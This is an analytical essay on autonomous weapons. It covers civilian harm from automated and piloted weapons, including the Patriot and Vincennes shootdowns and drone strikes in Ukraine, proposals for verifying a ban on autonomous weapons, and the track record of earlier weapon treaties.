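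Friendly fire is also easier to prevent than civilian deaths, because friendly units can broadcast their positions and civilians cannot. Broadcasting positions is the technology that would most obviously have helped Ramos, but it would have done little for the girls in Kunar. CNA reports that American forces brought friendly fire under control fairly early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Earlier accidents with automated weapons

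On 2 April 2003, an American early-warning aircraft tracked two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad and reported them as friendly. A Patriot missile battery, which defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, also tracked the jets but did not link its track to that report. Its software classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired a few seconds later, killing the jet's pilot. Ten days earlier, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members.

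An operator was in charge of the Patriot battery, but the human decision in the final seconds did almost nothing to prevent the accident. CNA lists earlier points at which people could have prevented it. Planners had set up no safe corridors for returning aircraft, the early-warning crew had not tried to reconcile its tracks with the battery's, and the battery did not check its decision with a higher headquarters that might have had more information. The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons depends on an operator's supervision, but the Patriot case suggests that supervision provides little protection when the operator has a few seconds and no independent information.

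On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system used radar and computers to track aircraft and guide missiles. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but that members of the crew had told the captain it was descending towards them. The captain believed the aircraft was an Iranian fighter and gave the order to fire.

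An automatic altitude check might have saved the airliner, and an extra check by a person might have saved the Navy pilot. Citing only one of these accidents can therefore make either automation or human control look like the answer. Both happened in air defence, where CNA expects telling military targets from civilian ones to be easiest for machines, and where speed gives armies the strongest reason to automate.

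### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been choosing its own target. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of that drone and other Molniyas that struck the city.

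Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. It held terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

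The missing antennas and the radio silence are weaker evidence than they appear, because a drone flown through a fibre-optic cable also needs no antenna and sends no radio signals, and a drone on a pre-programmed route can be just as silent. The code is better evidence, since a drone that only followed a route or a pilot's commands would have no need to recognise targets. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own but could not say what software they were running. The photographs showed modules from two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The Ukrainian investigators are also on one side of the war. Their account is detailed and plausible, but outsiders have not checked the most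 important part, the software on the drone that killed the three people.

Even if the investigators are right about everything, the case is hard to place in the usual categories. Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it selected what to hit. Its software reportedly recognised propane tanks. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are a specific target group that the operators had selected, which would make the drone only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But if the operators knew only that the station would probably have tanks, the drone made the selection itself.

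The drone reportedly failed to fly around a building near the petrol station and blew up beside it. It did not kill these people by mistaking them for soldiers. In Lewis and Ilachinski's terms, the weapon missed, as piloted drones and ordinary missiles sometimes do. A skilled pilot might have cleared the building and hit the propane, which could have killed more people.

The case therefore provides little evidence about whether machines recognise targets better or worse than people. Somebody chose to attack a petrol station in a city with a drone reportedly trained on tanks of gas, not on the people standing near them. The published description of the software includes none of the safeguards Arkin proposed, such as a check on expected civilian harm before firing. Arkin does not recommend this kind of weapon, but an army under no pressure to add such checks has apparently built one.

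### Whether it was the first

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Her claim does not rule out earlier deaths among soldiers or earlier killings by other countries' weapons. Earlier attacks may have occurred during a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 and during the civil war in Libya.

The Libyan case comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. In 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pursued retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted the troops down, and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel said these systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

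Many newspapers reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel had not said so. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or establish that the drones were choosing their own targets at the time. The manufacturer's chief executive said in 2021 that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. The weapon may have had an autonomous mode that nobody used, and wreckage would not necessarily show which mode was in use.

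This uncertainty will probably persist. According to Meduza, Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. Nobody has reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests. Soldiers who die in such attacks are harder to trace than civilians in a city, because fewer investigators can reach the site and both armies have reasons to keep quiet. There are far too few confirmed cases to calculate a rate of civilian deaths.

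### Whether a clear view produces restraint

Much of the hope that autonomous weapons will reduce civilian harm depends on better sensors and on machines that can get close to their targets. Remotely piloted drones already offer both, and they carry no crew who could be killed. They are therefore a partial test of the idea that people, or machines, will spare civilians if they can see them clearly and need not fear for themselves.

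In May 2013 President Obama said that conventional air power was less precise than drones and likely to cause more civilian casualties. But Common Dreams (2013) reported that Lewis, using military data on air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, had found that drone strikes were about ten times more likely than strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes* notes that he published the finding with Sarah Holewinski, who was then running the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group.

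The figure compares the share of strikes that harmed any civilians, so it does not show that drones killed ten times as many people. Drones and crewed aircraft may also have flown different missions. CNA says the finding was specific to that period and setting, but its explanation is plausible. Drone operations had a complicated chain of command, and people in one part of it did not share what they knew with others, as in Uruzgan. Forces also trusted the drone's cameras and precise weapons so much that they adopted inadequate procedures. An army that believed its autonomous weapons were safer than soldiers could easily do the same.

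The war in Ukraine is a much larger test. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine visits sites and verifies casualties one by one. Its *Deadly drones* (2025) covers short-range drones, not the large ones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Most short-range drones in use at the time sent live video to a pilot, who could steer them into a moving car or a person. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that the mission counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured from February 2022 to April 2025. About 89 percent of the casualties were in Ukrainian-controlled territory.

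The toll then rose. In 2025, these drones killed at least 580 civilians and injured 3,000, according to UN News' *Ukraine* (2026). The worst month was July 2026, for which Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports 111 killed and 710 injured, about 27 percent of all civilian casualties the UN verified that month. HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 68 and injured 380 in October, the latest month with figures, or 19 percent of the total. A temporary ceasefire around Oleshky, near Kherson, may explain some of the drop. During the ceasefire, the mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region, only from mines.

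Danielle Bell, who leads the mission, told UN Geneva (2025) that the cameras should help operators distinguish civilians from military targets, yet civilians "continue to be killed in alarming numbers". The UN monitors thought some of the attacks were intentional. Bell said in a UN Ukraine press release on the first half of 2026 that many people who had fled the front described feeling hunted while shopping for food, walking dogs or cycling. In May 2025 a separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder in their drone attacks on civilians around Kherson.

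These numbers don't show how often pilots hold back, because casualty counts leave out the pilot who sees a cyclist and turns away. Both armies fly enormous numbers of drones, mostly against soldiers, and the rise since 2022 may largely reflect their growing number. The figures do show that a clear view isn't enough to protect civilians. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped because they saw women's clothing and did not want to kill women, but a pilot who wants to kill civilians can use the same view to aim.

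A machine has no wish to kill civilians, but commanders whose unit attacks cyclists would have no reason to install software that prevents such attacks. Autonomy could reduce civilian deaths caused by fear and confusion in an army that wanted to avoid them. It would not stop deliberate killing, and might make it easier by removing pilots who could refuse.

Most civilian casualties in Ukraine that October came from weapons used without a pilot watching live. Missiles and long-range drones caused 55 percent, killing 177 people, and glide bombs dropped from aircraft caused another 18 percent. People chose where these weapons would land before launching them. Some long-range weapons might spare people if their sensors could call off an attack, provided the army using them wanted that capability.

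### What a fair comparison would need

The ideal test would resemble a medical trial, with an army randomly assigning similar missions to autonomous and human-controlled weapons and comparing the civilian deaths. No government has reported running such a trial, and it is hard to imagine one doing so. Commanders choose weapons to suit the mission, and the enemy changes tactics in response. Few offensive autonomous weapons have seen combat, and the armies that have used them publish little. It would also be indefensible to let an unproven machine attack people in order to measure its mistakes.

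Comparing ordinary combat records is no substitute, because an army would probably send its first autonomous weapons to the easiest places. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that the rate of civilian harm depends on the environment, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. Suppose that people carry out most attacks in towns and machines carry out most attacks in open country:

| | Attacks in towns that harm civilians | Attacks in open country that harm civilians | All attacks that harm civilians |
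|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |
| Autonomous | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

In this invented example, the machines are twice as dangerous as people both in towns and in open country, yet their overall record looks less than half as bad. An army could publish the last column in good faith and wrongly conclude that the machines are safer. A difference in missions may also have made drones in Afghanistan look worse than they were, if they flew more of the difficult ones.

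Testing software on past incidents would have a different flaw. Engineers could run recognition software on the Uruzgan video to see whether it detected the children. But Lewis's files contain incidents in which people harmed civilians, so the software could only match the human record or improve on it. A fair test would also include cases that people judged correctly, such as the crew who recognised the children in the road, but few armies keep careful records of attacks they decided not to make.

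A better approach would be to run the software alongside human crews without connecting it to a weapon. The software would record whether it would have fired, and investigators would later establish who had been there. The test would compare the software and the crews on the same scenes, including those where the crews held fire. It would still favour the crews in one respect, because the software could not move closer or wait longer, which is where Arkin expects machines to do best. Testers would have to study that separately, perhaps on a training range with actors, who would be less inventive than a real enemy.

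Any such test would have to count more than civilian deaths, because soldiers will stop using a machine that spares civilians by almost never firing. Testers would need to record how often soldiers and machines each miss a real enemy, hit their own troops or fail to notice someone surrendering. They would also need to know who made each decision, because an autonomous weapon will repeat the mistakes of people who carelessly compiled its target list. Investigators would have to visit the attack sites where they could, since attackers often do not learn whom they have killed. Even a perfect comparison would measure only the harm per attack, and total harm also depends on the number of attacks.

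If 5 percent of attacks by people harm civilians and a machine halves that rate, testers would need roughly 900 attacks by people and 900 by machines to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need as many again for each setting they wanted to judge separately. A software update could make the earlier results out of date.

In 2018, CNA urged governments to compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons, as analysts had already done for drones and crewed aircraft. It added that if autonomous weapons proved safer, the law of war might require armies to use them, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon.

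## Whether a ban could be verified

In the two-state game above, a state gained from cheating secretly only if its rival was unlikely to discover it in time. The chance of discovery depends on verification, the means by which treaty parties check one another's compliance.

### The same drone with different software

Inspectors have usually looked for physical differences between banned and permitted weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American government laboratory, recount this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and say that there is nothing comparable to measure in AI systems.

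A piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead, and may differ only in whether the software waits for a human command before attacking. Wallach admitted in *Communications of the ACM* that the difference might be "a few lines of code or a switch". He therefore called autonomy a feature that armies can add to many weapons, not a weapon in itself. Some loitering munitions already have both modes, and Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that one may switch between them depending on the mission. Counting a state's drones would not show how many can choose their own targets.

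The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, called arms control of autonomous weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for ways to verify it. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann quotes that verdict and partly agrees. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he writes that confirming in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself is "virtually impossible", but that it is possible to check afterwards whether a human ordered the attack.

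### An inspector visits a drone factory

Suppose a treaty bans offensive autonomous weapons, and an inspector visits a factory that makes 10,000 attack drones a month, all of them declared as piloted.

An inspector could count airframes, weigh warheads, and look for an antenna or fibre-optic connection. A drone with no way of receiving commands must either follow a fixed route or act on its own. But a working link is only weak evidence of human control because, as Gubrud (2014) pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a drone that can receive commands may also be able to operate without them. The inspector could also open a drone and look for a chip designed to run AI software. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. A drone with the chip is not necessarily autonomous,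 because terminal guidance can use the same chip. The inspector could therefore clear the simplest drones and catch crude violations, but would learn little about whether a drone with both a radio and a capable processor is autonomous.

An inspector could check for a forbidden physical part without opening every drone. If 1 percent of the drones contained one, opening 100 at random would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. But a software inspection would be out of date as soon as the owner loaded a new version. An engineer could do that the next day, or the army could keep the autonomous version on a server until a war began, with no visible change at the factory.

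A weapon's owner would refuse to show inspectors the source code, the trained recognition network and the pictures of targets used to train it. FlightGlobal reported a warning that states could hardly share a weapon's code without revealing its technical specifications. An enemy could use such information to disguise its tanks from a drone's recognition system or jam the drone's radio. Honest states would have the same reasons to refuse as cheats, so a refusal would not be evidence of cheating. Inspectors might struggle even with full access, because software is hard to read and its owner can deliberately obscure it.

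*AI Verification*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes limiting software inspections to "verification zones", such as the parts of a system that control the use of force. An inspector at the factory would check only that the AI could not trigger the warhead, and would not examine the navigation or radio software. The owner would have to reveal less and the inspector would have less to read, but the owner could still load different software the next day.

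### Records that show a human ordered the attack

Because software can change after an inspection, Altmann and the American physicist Mark Gubrud proposed checking what a weapon has done instead of what it could do. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that Altmann had co-founded. Their treaty would require a human to select every target and order every attack, apart from narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. States would prove that they had complied as follows:

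1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and identity codes for the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a program runs this record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.
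3. A sealed device stores the code and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because everybody would know how its hardware and software worked.
4. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which records separately when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes regularly, while the state keeps the records themselves.
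6. Later, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks, picked at random or because something looked suspicious, and checks that they still produce the same codes.

Altmann expects the wait to last months, probably not much more than a year, by which time the records would be of no use to the enemy. The codes alone reveal nothing about the fighting. An honest state could also use its records to disprove a false accusation.

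The scheme would catch a state that rewrote a record after an attack, and a registered drone that fired without an order. By the same arithmetic as in the factory, auditing 1 percent of attacks would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of 100 illegal attacks, and a 95 percent chance if there were 300. The scheme would not catch a state that flew unregistered drones without glass boxes. But investigators could see that a box was missing if enough of the drone survived, so part of the verification would involve checking hardware instead of software.

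An army could also evade it by approving the software's targets in bulk, since a record proves only that a command came before the attack. Gubrud and Altmann foresaw this and would require the commander to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, which is much stricter than most armies would accept. A loose definition of "selecting" a target would cause a similar problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, Gubrud complained that the Pentagon counts the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile as semi-autonomous, although it searches a wide area and its own computers tell enemy ships from civilian ones. If a treaty borrowed the Pentagon's wording, flawless records would show that such a missile complied.

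The harder problem is that the scheme best suits expensive aircraft that return to base. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, by Kallenborn's account, and many of them destroy themselves when they attack. Altmann suggests that such a drone could send its data to the control station just before it strikes, but he concedes that the rules for these weapons and the countermeasures against cheating still need work. The drone would also need a working radio link when the enemy is most likely to be jamming it. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons, which is convincing for a Reaper but less so for a cheap quadcopter that flies once. As far as Altmann's article indicates, nobody has tested the whole scheme, even in simulation.

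The scheme could still support the treaty now under discussion. The CCW expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would oblige states to operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Sealed records would be an obvious way to show compliance.

### Hardware that cannot fire by itself

Stuart Russell, one of the two researchers who announced the 2015 letter, proposed a way to make piloted weapons hard to convert into autonomous ones. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (Russell, 2022), he suggested that engineers design them with no connection between the onboard processors and the firing circuit. The computer could still fly the drone, but only a signal from the operator could release the missile. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code, and a software update could not convert the drone. A state that wanted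 to cheat would have to rewire its drones one at a time, which is slow and leaves evidence.

This would work for a drone that fires missiles or drops bombs. It would do much less for a loitering munition, because the computer that steers it also controls where the warhead goes, even if an operator armed the warhead by radio beforehand. The cheap drones that worry Russell most are often loitering munitions.

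Some AI researchers propose building the restriction into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes tamper-resistant processors that could prove how an AI chip has been running, or refuse to let it break a rule. States could use them to show each other that their drones need a human decision. Proof alone would be a weak safeguard, since a state could stop providing it at any moment. A chip that enforced the rule would be stronger, but Aarne and Petrie call this idea "quite speculative". They do not know how to turn an arms-control promise into a rule a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war starts. They also point out that a chip may be unable to tell whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

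The swapping problem is probably the more serious one for small drones. Their computers are cheap, widely sold and easy to replace, so restricting some chips would achieve little while others remained on sale.

### Controls on large-scale production

Under the chemical weapons treaty, states declare what their industrial chemical plants produce above certain amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check that nobody is diverting dangerous chemicals into weapons. Russell wants similar controls on civilian drones. Manufacturers would check their customers' identities and fit drones with kill switches and geofencing, which stops them flying in forbidden places. Intelligence agencies would watch for people buying parts in bulk or setting up assembly lines.

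Russell concedes that this would not stop people from making a few autonomous weapons at home. He thinks these would not be much worse than a few piloted drones, although they might make remote assassination easier. His concern is mass attacks. He expects purpose-built chips to allow weapons only a few centimetres across, a million of which would fit in a shipping container.

Production controls make more sense against armed groups than against armies. A private buyer has no lawful reason to collect 10,000 armed drones of any kind, so the authorities could intervene without knowing what software the drones ran. An army can buy 10,000 piloted drones openly and convert them later. Even an armed group could evade the controls by splitting its orders among front companies, buying in a country without controls, or removing the kill switches. Drones are also harder to control than chemicals, because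 chemical inspectors can focus on a limited list of dangerous substances, while the motors, batteries and cameras in a small attack drone are also used in toys and farm equipment.

A limit on total numbers would apply to armies too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could agree not to build up huge drone fleets, which would be relatively easy to verify without special chips. A state would then gain less by converting all its drones to autonomous operation overnight. However, counting military drones would be pointless if a country could quickly arm a large civilian fleet, and states already fighting with drones would be hard to persuade to accept a limit.

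Gubrud and Altmann also expect development to expose cheating, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which a state could not easily hide on a large scale. This is true of a new kind of aircraft, but an army could test target recognition on piloted drones while a human operator controlled the firing. Any treaty that allowed autonomous attacks on tanks would also make much of the testing legal.

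### Investigating attacks afterwards

Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, would focus on weapons already in use. Investigators could look for drones that react faster than a person could, or for hundreds of drones that adjust to events at the same moment. They could search wreckage for flight logs, software or an AI chip, check whether a radio receiver is missing, and intercept messages about how the enemy planned to use the drones. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage suggests that investigators can sometimes tell whether a drone was autonomous.

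The size of a swarm would not prove much about whether it was autonomous, because a computer can send many drones along routes that people chose in advance. Russell notes that companies already stage displays with more than 3,000 centrally controlled drones. A swarm that changed course when its targets moved would be better evidence. If a weapon has both an autonomous and a human-controlled mode, as the Kargu-2 may, its wreckage might not show which one was in use. Drones can also destroy their own electronics or encrypt their stored data. Investigators often come from the attacked country, which gives the accused government an easy excuse to reject their findings.

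Sealed records would help with several of these difficulties. Investigators who suspected that an attack had broken the ban could ask the state for its record of that time and place, and an innocent state would have a good reason to produce it. A state that could not would have to explain why, though it might have lost the record innocently, for example when a shell destroyed a control station. Combining sealed records with investigations seems to me more promising than using either alone, but it depends on the suspected state having joined the treaty.

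Investigation also comes only after the weapons have been used. In a long war, finding autonomous drones in the first month could give the other side time to adapt. In a week-long war or a massacre that took an afternoon, finding them would only help to assign blame.

### What newer AI research adds

Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the training of very large models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, including security features in the chips, sensors in data centres and interviews with staff. They say their methods would not necessarily cover small-scale AI, which may often be enough for narrow military uses. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to test whether the computing power behind a military AI system predicts how dangerous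 it is and, if it does, to build an international system for monitoring computing power. Such monitoring might work for software that plans whole campaigns, but it is unlikely to work for a drone that recognises tanks with a computer costing a few hundred dollars.

The methods in this research that rely on people suit drones better than the others do. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, and Gubrud and Altmann had already proposed making soldiers and citizens legally responsible for reporting violations. A handful of programmers could keep autonomous software secret, but thousands of soldiers would have to learn to use it, and some might reveal it. This safeguard would be weakest in countries that imprison whistleblowers.

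Secrecy looks like a more manageable problem than it did in 2013. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let states check treaty compliance without exposing secret details, much as Gubrud and Altmann's codes would. But autonomous software would be harder for inspectors to track than a warhead, which is a single physical object, because a military could copy the software from one drone to 50,000 within a day.

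### A ban without inspectors

Supporters of a ban reply that verification need not be complete. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. Wallach answers that those weapons were easier to define and that their use is easy to prove afterwards, whereas an army could hide that a drone chose its own target. He is right about the difference, which makes the laser ban only a limited precedent.

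Verification is better judged by whether a state could gain much from cheating before anyone noticed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system that is easy to improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that several imperfect methods may work well together. A few hundred hidden autonomous drones would rarely decide a war, so missing them would not matter much. The danger is a large piloted fleet that an army can make autonomous with one software update, because the army could then cheat on a large scale with little preparation.

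The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, and decades of negotiation failed to add any. Fujimoto and Benz blame three problems that also apply to drones: the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills, and the fact that most of the research also has peaceful uses.

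The treaty's origin explains why states accepted it anyway. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell recounts how American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. President Nixon concluded that they would make the United States less safe and gave them up in 1969, before the treaty existed. The United States could do this without trusting the Soviet Union because it thought it was better off without the weapons whatever the Soviets did.

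The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only when scientists began defecting in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

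These Soviet violations are strong evidence that a treaty without inspections cannot stop a determined great power, or even expose it quickly. They do not show that such a treaty is useless, since the United States did not resume making biological weapons when it found out. The United States had nuclear weapons, though, and had lost little by complying. An army with only piloted drones might lose a great deal against one whose drones could ignore jamming, so the biological weapons treaty is reassuring only if autonomy has little military value. Inspectors would have one advantage with attack drones, because an army benefits from them mainly by using them and each use may leave wreckage, whereas the Soviet Union could keep its germs in storage.

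Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that the most durable verification systems appeared when rivals stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to discover it. Governments do not yet seem to think small drones put them in that position, which may explain why few have volunteered for measures like glass boxes.

### How much depends on what is banned

| What the treaty forbids | What inspectors could check beforehand | What investigators could check afterwards |
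|---|---|---|
| All armed drones | Weapon mounts, bomb bays and warheads | Whether a drone carried out the attack |
| All offensive autonomy | Little, if a drone has a radio and a capable processor | Records, reaction speed and wreckage |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Warheads, as a clue | What the drone attacked, and any target list in its software |
| Mass use of small autonomous drones | Stockpiles, bulk purchases and the size of the drones | How many attacked, and whether they adapted |

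The first option would be the easiest to verify, and Altmann thinks it would have been the best for international security, but he accepts that it is too late because about forty countries own armed drones. A ban on all offensive autonomy is much harder to verify, but investigators could apply a simple rule that a human must have ordered each attack.

The ICRC's proposal would lose that simple rule, because it would still allow some autonomous attacks on tanks. A legal tank-hunting drone would already have the camera, chip and software to attack autonomously, and adding people to its list of targets might need only a new data file. The warhead could give a factory inspector a clue, because one designed to pierce armour is a poor choice for hunting individuals, but a warhead that scatters fragments works against both people and trucks. The evidence might be better after an attack. If several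 drones dive on people walking alone in open fields, their owner can hardly claim they were aiming at tanks. Gubrud and Altmann's records would still be useful, but they would have to store the permitted targets, area and time limit that the commander set at launch, instead of an order for each attack.

Mass use is the hardest thing to hide, but investigators would see most of the evidence only after people had died. Russell describes a compromise that a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban discussed in 2019. It would rule out swarms of tiny autonomous weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. It was modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell thinks this would be better than nothing, but warns that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit, that a black market would probably appear, and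 that people would come to accept machines deciding whom to kill.

If a ban on small autonomous drones left small piloted drones legal, inspectors could weigh a drone but would still have to work out whether it was autonomous. The ban would be simple to check only if it covered every small armed drone, and armies now use those in enormous numbers.

At the other extreme, autonomous weapons such as submarines that hunt other submarines could threaten a major power's most important forces. Gubrud and Altmann think their scheme is enough for weapons used against soldiers and ordinary military targets, but say states may need stronger measures where the stakes are strategic. States would also be most tempted to hide these strategic weapons and least willing to let inspectors examine them.

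## Whether weapon bans hold, and where treaty talks stand

Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless", and Walsh answered with a list of bans that had worked. The record doesn't fully support either view, because some bans collapsed as soon as a war began while others have lasted for decades.

### Submarines and poison gas

The worst failure was the attempt to restrain submarines. The London Protocol of 1936 barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship without first putting everyone on board in a place of safety. Every major navy accepted the rule, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning. Germany soon abandoned the rule altogether, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack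 on Pearl Harbor.

A submarine that obeyed the rule had to surface to search a merchant ship, giving up the concealment that protected it and made it useful. Even a merchant ship with one gun could then sink the submarine, which also had no room for rescued passengers. The judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because American submarines had fought the same way in the Pacific.

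The ban on poison gas also began badly. A declaration of 1899 had outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas, but gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned its use, though states could still make and store it. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Italy had ratified it but still used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq, also a member, used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Yet in the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks of gas and never used them in battle against one another.

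The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession and creating an inspectorate. It has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, then kept using chlorine and sarin against its own towns.

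Most of these attackers chose victims who had few gas masks and could not retaliate with gas. Gas is much less useful against a modern army, which has protective suits and may have gas of its own. The ban has therefore worked better between states that could have gassed each other than for the people who most needed its protection.

### Blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions

In 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It came into force in 1998. The United States, Russia and China have joined it, but North Korea has not. Walsh noted in The Conversation that China and the United States had already developed such lasers, but that no army was using them on the battlefield in 2015. There is still no confirmed case of an army using one in war. This is the best compliance record of any ban discussed here, but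 it's hard to know how much the ban contributed. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, and the protocol still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Russia, the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined. Walsh wrote in 2015 that states had destroyed 46 million mines, and the total has since passed 55 million. States outside the treaty still hold an estimated 45 to 50 million, and Russia holds more than half of those.

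Casualties are a better measure of what the treaty achieved. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Clearance work and the end of several wars explain some of the early fall, and recent wars explain much of the rise. The treaty also seems to have influenced some states that refused to join. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, though in November 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which had promised not to acquire any when it joined the treaty.

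The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans bombs, rockets and shells that scatter smaller explosives, many of which fail to explode on landing and can kill people later. Members have destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained about 179 million of these smaller explosives, and no member is known to have used the weapon since joining. But Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China, India and Israel are not members. Russia and Ukraine have fired cluster munitions in the current war, and the United States began sending Ukraine large numbers of them in July 2023.

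Walsh is therefore right that "virtually useless" is too strong, but his claim that stigma limited the use of mines and cluster munitions is most accurate for countries at peace. He also counted the treaties banning these weapons among the UN's bans, although governments negotiated both outside the CCW because its members could not agree on a ban.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five countries near Russia have since left one or both treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

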